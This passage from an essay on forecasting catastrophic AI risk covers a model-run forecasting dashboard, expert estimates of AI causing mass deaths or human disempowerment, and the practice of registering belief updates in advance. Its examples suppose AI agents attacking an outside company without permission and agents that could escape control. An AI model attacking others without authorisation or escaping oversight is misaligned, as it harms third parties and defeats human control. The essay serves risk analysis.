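The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard on which four leading AI models make such forecasts. The dashboard covers incidents of many sizes, catastrophes, and human disempowerment, which is closer to takeover than a death toll is. In September 2026, the models' median estimate was a 6% chance that AI would cause the deaths of at least 10% of humanity by 2050, compared with the expert panel's earlier estimate of 2%.

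Someone who forecast small disasters well could still be wrong about large ones. The panel's experts thought a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity by 2050 was about a thirtieth as likely as the lesser event, although it would kill at least 16 million times as many people as an event with 50 deaths. Historically, disasters ten times as deadly have been roughly ten times as rare. The experts must therefore think the worst AI disasters would happen in a different way from ordinary ones, and counting ordinary disasters can't test that belief.

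### Registering updates in advance

People can reinterpret almost any event to fit what they already think, as the two readings of the Hugging Face break-in show. This is harder to do if they write down beforehand what they would conclude from the event. Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of AI takeover at 2% and gives a 30% chance that, by the end of 2028, AI agents will again attack an outside company without permission. If they would raise their estimate to 3% after such an attack, they have to lower it to about 1.6% if there isn't one. Someone who isn't willing to lower it should either raise their estimate now or accept that an attack would give them little reason to change it.

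The record should define the event precisely enough that a stranger could decide whether it had happened, including whether an attack counts if the developer had told the agents to attack something else. The forecaster should also name an outcome that would make them less worried, such as several years in which much more capable agents have many opportunities to escape and don't take them.

AI models could help by making large numbers of conditional forecasts, but these can't be relied on yet. Alexander reports that AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier. The institute is now using the strategy game *Freeciv* to study the problem. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and play it again to see what would have happened otherwise.
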